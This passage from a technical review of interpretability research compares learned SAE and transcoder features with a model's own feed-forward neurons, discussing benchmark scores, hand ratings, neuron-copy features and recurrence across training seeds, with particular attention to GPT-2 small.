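
Ye and colleagues argued that few studies had systematically compared learned features with the units the model already has. They treated a feed-forward layer as a dictionary that needs no training, and tested its neurons with SAEBench, a set of tests designed for SAEs. They also tested a top-k version that keeps the ten neurons with the largest positive or negative activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Another version corrected for differences in the length of the output vectors, but this had little effect.

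The study covered five models, including GPT-2 small, for which it used OpenAI's SAEs with 32,000 features per layer and the transcoders from Dunefsky and colleagues. Ye and colleagues published the GPT-2 scores only as graphs. They gave exact figures for the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has gated neurons:

| Measure | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top ten neurons | Neurons with random weights |
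|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of units that ever fire | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.984 | 1.000 |
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Explanation score | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Editing a fact: other facts unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
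| Editing a fact: target fact changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| Removing a misleading cue | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

The explanation score is the share of 14 passages that GPT-4o correctly labels as active or inactive after describing a unit. The SAE's lead of 0.072 over the neurons is about one more correct passage out of 14. Ye and colleagues report that exactly two of the 14 passages activate the unit, so always answering "inactive" would score 0.86, higher than anything in the table. The scores are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they don't show what proportion of units have a good explanation.

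Ye and colleagues also note that differences between methods are typically much smaller than the variation between seeds or layers. Their ranges of two standard errors are ±0.27 for the SAE's explanation score and ±0.25 for the neurons'. But overlapping ranges don't prove that the methods are equally good. Some datasets are probably harder for every method, and comparing the methods within each dataset would remove that source of variation. The SAEs' advantage on explanations and misleading cues was slight but consistent.

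The SAE's advantage over the full set of neurons looks more substantial when measured from the random network's 0.679. The SAE scores 0.103 above that baseline, while the full set of neurons scores only 0.031 above it. The top ten neurons score 0.093 above it, nearly as much as the SAE. Llama 3.1 8B showed much the same pattern, with 0.817 for the SAE, 0.751 for all neurons and 0.807 for the top ten.

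However, the top ten neurons nearly match the SAE's explanation score only because they leave out most of what the layer does, as their low explained variance shows. The SAE keeps far more, using roughly 100 active features per token. The top-ten version also lacks a proper baseline, because the random network in the table kept all its neurons. Keeping only the strongest activations might make a random network's neurons easier to explain too.

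The top-k result may not carry over to GPT-2. Ye and colleagues also tested seven sizes of Pythia, which has ungated neurons like GPT-2's. In the model with 3,072 neurons per layer, the same number as GPT-2 small, the explanation score was 0.734 for all neurons and 0.731 for the top ten. The two scores differed by less than 0.01 in six of the seven models. This may be because the tests count any positive activation as firing. Gated neurons can be positive on a large share of tokens, so a cutoff would help them more.

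### Finding and changing a known concept

Sparse probing tests whether a few units can identify a property such as positive sentiment. It picks the units whose average activation differs most between texts with and without the property, then trains a classifier on them. The SAE beat the neurons by only 0.019, and both had ranges of about ±0.16. Keeping more neurons per token improved probing but lowered the explanation score, so the best number to keep depends on the researcher's goal.

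The SAE's clearest lead was in removing a misleading cue, where it scored 0.170 and the neurons scored 0.041. The test resembles one in which Marks and colleagues stopped a classifier from using gender to predict profession. The score is the share of the accuracy lost to the cue that returns after ablating the 20 units most associated with it. For example, if accuracy rises from 60% to 65% and a classifier trained on the right concept would reach 90%, the score is 0.17.

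Ye and colleagues are cautious about this measure because changing the number of ablated units can move the score from below 0.1 to above 0.4. A fixed limit of 20 units may also favour the SAE, because 20 features could be a fifth of those active on a token, while 20 neurons are probably a much smaller share of the active neurons.

The two editing measures come from RAVEL, a benchmark of related facts about the same subject, such as Japan's capital and its continent. A good edit changes one fact and leaves the others alone. In Gemma, edits using neurons or features almost never changed the target fact. (The paper's table marks lower scores on this measure as better, but the measure's definition implies that higher is better.) The high scores for leaving other facts unchanged are unimpressive, because an edit that does nothing would score perfectly.

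These results depend on the choice of SAE. Ye and colleagues used standard public SAEs, so their comparison doesn't rule out a larger advantage for newer designs. One such design, the Matryoshka SAE, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. It did best on five of the eight measures in Neuronpedia's *SAEBench*, including absorption, RAVEL and removing a misleading cue.

### Two hundred units rated by hand

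To check the automatic scores, Ye and colleagues drew 50 units at random from each of four sources in the same Gemma layer. One of the researchers looked at the ten passages that activated each unit most, without knowing the unit's source. The researcher called a unit "superficial" if it responded to a surface pattern such as the word "now", and "conceptual" if it responded to a broader idea such as coasts or university degrees.

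| Source | Superficial | Conceptual | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top ten neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Neurons and SAE features were almost equally hard to read. The annotator found no clear pattern in about 70% of each. However, samples of 50 are too small to rule out a real difference of well over ten percentage points.

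The transcoder had 27 readable features, compared with 14 readable neurons. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance, but most of it comes from features for surface patterns, and the difference in conceptual units was only three.

The annotator also tried to guess where each unit came from. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The annotator recognised 86% of the units from the full set of neurons, but only 28% of the top-ten neurons, 13% of the SAE features and 18% of the transcoder features. The annotator recognised the neurons by their small and highly variable activations, not by their meaning. The readability ratings were therefore not fully blind, even though the source was hidden, because the annotator could have recognised many neurons while rating them.

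One annotator's ratings can show that the supposed superiority of SAE features isn't obvious to every careful reader, but not how much readers would disagree or whether a specialist in law or programming would have found patterns this annotator missed. Having several annotators rate the same units, with the activations on a common scale, would address both problems. This would be especially useful for GPT-2 small, whose neurons might be easier or harder to read than Gemma's.

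### Changing a city's country in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, ran a version of the RAVEL test on GPT-2 small. They tried to change the country that the model associates with a city without changing the continent, and vice versa. For example, replacing the values of the "country" units for Toronto with those for Tokyo should make GPT-2 place Toronto in Japan but still in North America.

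They used 40 cities with single-token names whose country and continent GPT-2 could correctly name, and included five solved examples in each prompt. Pairing the cities gave 1,600 swaps for country and 1,600 for continent. For each type of unit, they trained a mask to select which units to swap. They averaged two accuracies, one for changing the target fact and one for preserving the other.

They compared four public SAEs with what they call neurons. But they ran every test on the residual stream, so these "neurons" are its 768 coordinates, not hidden units in a feed-forward layer. To see how well a method could do, they also used distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS uses the correct answers to learn a rotation of the stream, so that some of the new dimensions represent the country and others the continent. When the target was the country, the scores were as follows:

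| Units | Score after layer 1 | Score after layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream coordinates | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI's SAE | 73 | 70 |
| Bloom's SAE | 43 | 64 |
| Two end-to-end SAEs | 54 and 59 | 44 and 44 |
| DAS | 94 | 94 |

Only OpenAI's SAE matched the coordinates, and this is a modest achievement because the coordinates themselves separated country from continent poorly. To change the country in layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the coordinates. This changed the country correctly 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped 12% of the coordinates, which preserved the country 97% of the time but changed the continent correctly only 48% of the time.

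Swapping everything in the first case and nothing in the second would give numbers close to these if slightly under half the pairs of cities shared a continent. OpenAI's SAE, the only one that matched the baseline, had almost the same pattern. Both therefore seem to have barely separated the two facts.

Poor reconstruction may explain some of the SAEs' failures. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer-1 stream with its reconstruction from Bloom's SAE, GPT-2 got only about half of the city facts right, even without swaps. OpenAI's SAE preserved 95% of the facts. Adding each SAE's error back during the swaps would help distinguish bad features from bad reconstruction. The results for an end-to-end SAE look inconsistent, because its reconstruction preserved only 1% of the facts but swaps using it changed the country correctly 86% of the time.

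DAS shows that directions for separating the two facts exist, at least for these cities. But the researchers randomly divided the swaps between training and testing, so the same 40 cities could appear in both. In 768 dimensions, a linear method can separate 40 points in almost any way. A test on new cities would show whether DAS found a general representation of countries and continents or a solution that works only for this list.

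### The same comparison in a larger benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compared methods across four tasks and several models. In one part, researchers start with a proposed algorithm for a task and look for the units that represent a particular variable in it. They test those units with activation patching, checking whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

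DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than "neurons", a word used in an unusual sense here, as in Chaudhary and Geiger's study. Mueller and colleagues define neurons as hidden vectors that no method has transformed into features. In a layer's output or the residual stream, these are ordinary coordinates, which lack the privileged status that GELU gives to real neurons.

The benchmark can also establish little about GPT-2 small. The model got 92% of the Mary-and-John prompts right, but at most 10% on arithmetic and 6% on the multiple-choice tasks. Looking inside a model for a variable from an algorithm makes little sense if the model can't do the task, so only the Mary-and-John task is useful for GPT-2. The general conclusion about SAEs must rest largely on the other models.

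Supervised methods can do better than DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), a report on a competition based on the benchmark, describes substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions. Some of the relevant information may therefore not lie along straight directions in the model. But a more flexible method could also compute a variable from other information, and then appear to have found that variable in the model.

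### Random networks score well too

Heap and colleagues tested whether explanation scores depend on what a model has learned. They trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Some of these versions used the weights from before training, and in others the researchers replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and scored the descriptions with the fuzzing task.

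For the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping scores, while a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector scored close to chance. In an ordinary random network, "return" starts as the same vector every time, and the random layers may preserve enough of that information for an SAE to find it. This helps to explain the overlap, because a feature that fires on "return" is easy to describe even though the network has learned nothing about the word.

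The gap between trained and random models was larger for small models, so GPT-2 small's explanation scores may reflect learning more than those of larger models do. But the problem affects neurons as well as SAEs. In Ye and colleagues' Gemma results, the neurons of a random network had an explanation score of 0.679, close to the trained neurons' 0.710.

Random networks did produce different kinds of features from trained ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose in later layers, but in random networks it stayed low, so their features mostly remained tied to one or a few tokens.

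Low entropy is a useful warning that a feature may not be abstract, but high entropy doesn't prove that it is, because a feature that responds to unrelated words would also have high entropy. A random network can produce features for single words, which suggests giving more weight to the conceptual units in the hand ratings than to the superficial ones. Transcoders had only a small lead in conceptual units.

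### Correlated properties

High probing scores can be misleading because a classifier may rely on something that only correlates with the concept. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of French and English texts, and accented letters appear in 90% of the French texts and 5% of the English ones. A unit that detects only accents would identify the language with 92.5% accuracy. Someone might label it a French unit, although it would miss French text without accents and respond to Spanish. Ye and colleagues raise this concern about their own probing results, since neurons in random networks also scored quite well.

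Units with low probing scores aren't necessarily bad either. In an exchange on the Alignment Forum, Marks argued that even an SAE that perfectly divided a model's activations into understandable features might not give classifiers that work much better on new data. In his view, such experiments test whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few sensible concepts, not whether an SAE has found the right concepts. Changing the unit and observing the effect is a more direct test, provided the edit also leaves related facts unchanged.

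### Activations outside the top examples

Most descriptions, whether written by people or language models, rely heavily on the passages that activate a unit most. These passages can give a very incomplete picture of a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a neuron fires at strength 8 on legal terms, which make up one token in 10,000, and at strength 1 on various unrelated words, which make up one token in 100. Over a million tokens, its activation would total 800 on the legal terms and 10,000 on the other words. Its top examples would all be about law, but legal terms would account for only 7% of its total activation.

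*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* addressed this problem by recalculating its explanation scores on randomly selected passages. It concluded that using the strongest examples did not account for the high scores of SAE features. However, sparse features rarely fire on random passages, so the researchers expected this test to underestimate SAE features compared with units that fire more often.

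It would be fairer to sample passages from each part of a unit's range of activations and report the scores separately. A description might then score well on a neuron's strongest activations and poorly on its weaker ones, which would show where it stops being accurate. For tracing, researchers could also weight each passage by the unit's effect on GPT-2's predictions, since even a weak activation can matter if it changes the next token.

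## How many learned features are copies of neurons, and what the others add

Learned features may score only slightly better than neurons partly because many of them are close copies of single neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found many features with almost the same weights as a single neuron. In seven of the 13, these near-copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations in the second half of the model. Some of the other features capture concepts that no single neuron does, but many of them fail to reappear when researchers train the transcoder again. Nobody seems to have run these tests on GPT-2.

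### Matching features to neurons

A feature and a neuron each have a direction that they read and a direction that they write, so their weights are easy to compare. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if both of its directions are close to those of the same neuron. For a GPT-2 neuron with input weights $w_i$ and output vector $v_i$, and a feature with encoder direction $e_f$ and decoder direction $d_f$, the condition would be

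$$\cos(e_f, w_i) > \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \cos(d_f, v_i) > \tau$$

The cutoff $\tau$ is 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the analysis. It isn't entirely arbitrary, because most of the transcoders had a distinct cluster of features above it.

Gated neurons need an extra step because they have two sets of input weights, $w_i$ and $g_i$. A strongly positive activation usually means both $w_i\cdot x$ and $g_i\cdot x$ are large and positive, so the input points roughly along $w_i + g_i$. A strongly negative activation usually means $g_i\cdot x$ is large and negative instead, so the input points roughly along $w_i - g_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each gated neuron as two units with these two input directions and opposite output vectors. A GPT-2 neuron would need only one unit, since its activation never falls far below zero.

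Features whose input and output weights both matched a neuron's usually behaved like that neuron. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers took features whose decoders closely matched a neuron's output vector and used the neuron's activation to predict when each feature fired. The median AUROC was about 0.98 or higher when the feature's encoder also had a cosine of at least 0.7 with the neuron's input direction, but only 0.61 when that cosine was between 0.3 and 0.5. A match on the output side alone is therefore weak evidence that a feature behaves like the neuron.

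Even the best matches aren't exact copies. In one layer of the same model, neuron features typically fired about a third as often as their neurons, counting a neuron as firing when it is among the 32 most active in the layer.

### A small part of the dictionary, a large part of the activity

Neuron features make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary. The figures below come from a layer two-thirds of the way through each Gemma 3 model and use a cutoff of 0.6. All four transcoders have 262,144 features.

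| Model | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% |

By these figures, the average neuron feature in the 4B model fires about 18 times as often as the average other feature. Neuron features make up a larger share of the dictionary in larger models, partly because those models have more neurons to copy. The smallest model has 6,912 neurons per layer and the largest has 21,504.

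With a cutoff of 0.7 and an average over the second half of each model, the shares are lower, and neuron features account for 14% to 59% of activations, depending on the transcoder. In the first half, the range is 10% to 46%. The share rises from the first half to the second in 11 of the 13 transcoders.

In attribution graphs, too, neuron features make up a larger share of the later layers. In eight of the nine transcoders tested, at least 40% of the features in the last third of the layers were neuron features. In the first third, the share was never above 33%. The late part of such a graph therefore often shows features that approximate neurons, while the early part consists mostly of features that don't closely match any neuron in the model.

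### Agreement with the layer's Jacobian

A layer's Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Each entry is the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes as one coordinate of the input changes. For a feed-forward layer in GPT-2 small, with the normalised vector as input, it would be a 768-by-768 matrix:

$$J = \sum_i \mathrm{GELU}'(z_i)\; v_i\, w_i^{\top}$$

The Jacobian of a transcoder has the same form, but the sum runs over its active features:

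$$\hat J = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\, e_f^{\top}$$

Shabalin and Piotrowski treated each matrix as one long list of numbers and measured the agreement between the two as a cosine. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3. It was just as high with the neuron features alone, but about 0.05 with the other features alone. Across the late layers, each layer's most active neurons did at least as well as the full transcoder when the number of neurons matched the number of active features.

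Neuron features have an advantage on this test because the Jacobian is a sum over neurons. A feature that usefully summarises several neurons would score worse. Suppose four neurons always fire together, each with a slope of 1. Their input directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and so are their output directions. A single feature could read the sum of their inputs and write the sum of their outputs, but its cosine with their combined Jacobian would be only 0.5, because it also connects each neuron's input to the outputs of the other three.

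A feature with a low score therefore responds to small changes differently from the layer, though it may still be meaningful. But if most of the other features were clean summaries of a few neurons each, they would probably score well above 0.05.

### Training the transcoder again

A feature that reflects something real in the model should reappear if researchers retrain the transcoder with a different random seed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. These were TopK transcoders, which kept only the 64 most active features on each token. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had a feature whose encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with its own.

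| Features in each transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

More than 90% of neuron features recurred at each of these sizes. Of the other features, about 9% recurred in the smallest transcoder and 1% in the largest. Making the dictionary about 30 times larger only doubled the number of recurring features.

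Many of the other features also stayed partly aligned with their initial directions. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the median cosine between a feature's initial and final encoder directions was close to zero for neuron features and 0.48 for the rest. When the researchers initialized the encoders with the neurons' input directions instead of random ones, the share of features with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The number of features that resemble neurons therefore depends partly on how the encoders are initialized.

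Recurrence and movement overlap as evidence, although the researchers present them as separate. Suppose a feature keeps a cosine of $c$ with its random starting direction in each run, and the rest of it is identical in both runs. The two starting directions are almost perpendicular, so the two final versions have a cosine of about $1-c^2$. If $c$ is 0.6, that cosine is 0.64, and the feature fails the recurrence test even though both runs learned the same thing. This could affect a large share of the other features, since their cosines with their starting directions were spread almost evenly across the range.

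Results from JumpReLU transcoders also weaken the claim that only neuron features are stable. One with 262,000 features had 13,000 neuron features but 67,000 recurring ones, so at least 54,000 recurring features weren't neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain this large group of recurring features. In another JumpReLU run, most of the features that ever fired had moved well away from their starting directions. These results matter for GPT-2 because Dunefsky and colleagues trained its transcoders with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, not with TopK.

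### Replacing layers with their most active neurons

Another test is whether a model still makes the same predictions when only a few neurons per token remain. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than thresholded neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result in Gemma 3 4B when they simply kept the most active neurons in each layer. They then added a trained linear correction. If $y$ is the output of the remaining neurons, the corrected output is

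$$\hat y = W y + b$$

where $W$ is a square matrix that starts as the identity. With this correction, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original ones than they did with transcoders, as measured by KL divergence. Reconstruction was still substantially worse than with transcoders. The same pattern held across models. The researchers conclude that some of what transcoders capture improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour.

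But the comparison favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly to reduce KL divergence and gave the transcoders no such tuning. The correction is also not sparse. In Gemma 3 4B, $W$ has 6.6 million weights per layer and changes every neuron's output vector, so the corrected neurons are no longer exactly the model's own. A fairer test would give both methods the same correction.

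Neurons also had mixed results in attribution graphs. With 10 to 100 units per token, graphs built from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public transcoders, scored higher on a measure of completeness than graphs built from neurons, but graphs built from TopK transcoders didn't.

### What the other features add

Transcoders' advantage over neurons is clearest for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "public health". For each phrase, they searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the unit that best distinguished the phrase from text with only one of the two words. The passage that most strongly activated this unit contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases when the units were Gemma Scope features and in 0.0% when they were neurons.

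Together, the neurons still carry the information. A single neuron distinguished the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89, depending on the layer, but eight neurons reached 0.98 or 0.99. One would expect this pattern if the model stored phrases in superposition across its neurons, and it also fits the finding that early layers have relatively few neuron features.

The result depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, units from a Matryoshka transcoder matched the phrase 21.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% for units from an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons. On 113 broader classification tasks, covering subjects such as sentiment, code and toxicity, single neurons did at least as well on average as single transcoder features in all eight models tested.

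Features also stay interpretable over more of their activation range than neurons do. Claude Haiku 4.5 was shown ten passages for each of two units and had to decide which unit a further passage belonged to. It did about as well with neurons as with transcoder features when the passages came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse with neurons when they came from the whole range.

This advantage has limits. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) report in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* that many SAE features are also interpretable only at high activations. They restricted every activation to zero or one, which made the features easier to interpret but increased the reconstruction error.

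One example shows how a transcoder can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons. When Gemma 3 4B is asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three relevant neurons activate in layer 22, none of them specific to red. One responds to "red" and "transparent", another to colour words in general, and the third to similar-sounding tokens such as "ted" and "red". A TopK transcoder had features whose strongest examples contained only "red". One feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.73 with the output vector of the red-or-transparent neuron, but 0.85 with a mixture of four neurons. That neuron and the colour neuron had the largest weights in the mixture, so the feature seems to combine an ambiguous neuron with another that resolves the ambiguity.

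Gemma Scope didn't do this on the same prompt. The relevant features in its graph were all neuron features, and one still responded to both "red" and "transparent". Separating a neuron's meanings may also not require a dictionary. For 50 random neurons, the researchers used transcoder features to divide each neuron's strong activations into groups, and a language model could tell the groups apart 94% of the time. It could do so 93% of the time when the groups came from k-means clustering applied directly to the activations of the layer's neurons.

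The features that don't match neurons may also affect behaviour more than Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the output as 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had linked to addition. Removing the 63 features most like neurons lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, so Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that those features are artifacts of training. But removing all 87 lowered accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 seem to matter once the others are gone, perhaps because the two groups can partly substitute for each other.

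### Why Ye and colleagues found so few matches

Ye and colleagues had reached an apparently opposite conclusion. In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, only 527 of a transcoder's 16,384 features, or 3.2%, matched a neuron. Another 66% had a cosine similarity below 0.3 with every neuron.

They used a much stricter cutoff of 0.9 but applied it only to the decoder side. They also looked for the highest cosine instead of the highest absolute cosine. A feature that copied the negative side of a gated neuron would have an output direction opposite to the neuron's, so they would have missed it.

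The share also depends heavily on how it is counted. The 527 features make up 3.2% of the dictionary, but if they fired 18 times as often as the others, as neuron features did in Gemma 3 4B, they would account for 37% of activations.

The cutoff can't explain the whole gap. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that 55.9% of neurons had a match in a 32,000-feature transcoder, even with a cutoff of 0.9 on the decoder side alone. The equivalent figure for Ye and colleagues is 5.7%. Differences in model, layer and transcoder training probably explain much of the gap.

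The two studies agree that most features in a dictionary aren't close copies of neurons. Ye and colleagues also read samples of up to 50 units from each of three groups. They found broader concepts in 16 of the matched units, 14 of the transcoder features with no similar neuron, and 8 of the neurons with no similar feature. Features without a matching neuron can therefore be about as meaningful to a reader as those with one, although this doesn't show that the model uses them.

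### Stable features and universal neurons

Researchers have tested learned features by retraining the dictionary and neurons by retraining the model. The resulting percentages look comparable but answer different questions.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares SAEs trained on the same activations with different random seeds. For a feed-forward layer in Pythia-160M, two SAEs with 32,000 features shared 42% of them. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30%. Some of the unshared features were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. An SAE can therefore lack an interpretable feature just because of its random seed.

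GPT-2 may be a more favourable case. Paulo and Belrose note that in earlier studies, SAEs for GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU. Paulo and Belrose also found in their own GPT-2 tests that SAEs with an ordinary sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK ones.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for GPT-2, from 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. Many features reappeared in nearly all the others, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features fired less than half as often as the stable ones and more often responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. Removing them damaged reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when the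 researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for how rarely they fire.

However, the unstable features from one SAE covered nearly the same region of the activation space as those from another, so they weren't just noise. Their individual directions differed, much as different pairs of axes can describe every point on the same map. Some of the transcoder features that failed to recur in Gemma could likewise be different descriptions of the same information, but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this. Even if they were, that would only partly reassure someone tracing circuits, because the links run between individual features and would change with the choice of directions.

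Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. For each neuron, they found the most correlated neuron in every other model and averaged these correlations. They then subtracted the same average computed after randomly rotating the other models' neurons. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5, as it was for 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 small and 1.23% in GPT-2 medium.

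Many of the universal neurons belonged to recognisable families. Some responded to a single word or letter, others to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form, or a topic. Many neurons in later layers raised or lowered the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.74% after 100,000 steps to 5.71% after 300,000, and more than 80% of them stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is surprising, since the others make up about 94% of the neurons. It needs checking because it is hard to reconcile with Knittel and Pfister's test, in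 which masking a random 25% of neurons' input connections did noticeable damage.

The two kinds of retraining compare as follows:

| What researchers retrain | What it tests | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary, on the same model | Whether the method gives the same units each time | Identical, since there is nothing to retrain | 42% shared in Pythia-160M; about 75% average recurrence in GPT-2 |
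| The model itself | Whether different models develop the same units | 4.16% universal in GPT-2 small | No equivalent figure in these studies |

The low percentage of universal neurons suggests that most explanations of individual neurons won't carry over to a retrained GPT-2. It isn't evidence that features are more faithful, because a neuron that doesn't recur in another GPT-2 is still part of its own model, and removing it changes what that model computes. A feature that doesn't recur in another dictionary for the same model raises a different doubt, since only the description of the model has changed. Researchers could compare features on the same terms by training a dictionary for each of the five models and matching the features by their activations.

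### Running the check on GPT-2

None of the 13 transcoders is for GPT-2, and all the models they cover have gated neurons. Each GPT-2 neuron has a single input direction, which makes the comparison simpler but could change the result. A transcoder for a gated layer can give a neuron two features, one for each sign. If each neuron in GPT-2 small had no more than one copy, copies would make up at most 3,072 of the 24,576 features in each transcoder, or 12.5%. The smaller Gemma models had fewer neuron features than the larger ones, which might suggest a low share in GPT-2 small, but this is weak evidence because the architectures differ.

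The basic check needs no new training, because Dunefsky and colleagues released a transcoder for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. For every pair of a feature and a neuron in the same layer, a researcher would compute the cosine between their input directions and the cosine between their output directions. Each layer has 75 million pairs, which is a small calculation for a modern GPU. Both sets of input directions must treat LayerNorm's learned scale the same way, or real matches could look weaker than they are.

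Running the transcoders on ordinary text would then show what share of each layer's feature activations comes from neuron features. The same run could show whether the matched neurons fire on the same tokens as those features, and how well each group of features agrees with the layer's Jacobian. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2's feed-forward outputs would allow a similar check, which would compare each feature's encoder and decoder directions with the neurons' output vectors. In SAEs of this kind for Gemma 3 4B, 83% of the features that resembled neurons appeared again when training was repeated with a new seed, compared with 1.2% of the other features.

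Testing whether features in GPT-2's transcoders recur across training runs, and how far they move during training, would require training a second set of transcoders and saving their initial weights. Each transcoder takes about half an hour to train on one A100 GPU, so a set for all 12 layers would take around six hours.

The date task would be a good case for comparing individual features with individual neurons, since Hanna and colleagues' neurons and Dunefsky and colleagues' features come from the same layer. If the features match the neurons, the two studies described much the same units. If they don't, researchers could ablate the features and the neurons separately on the same prompts and compare how the predicted years change.
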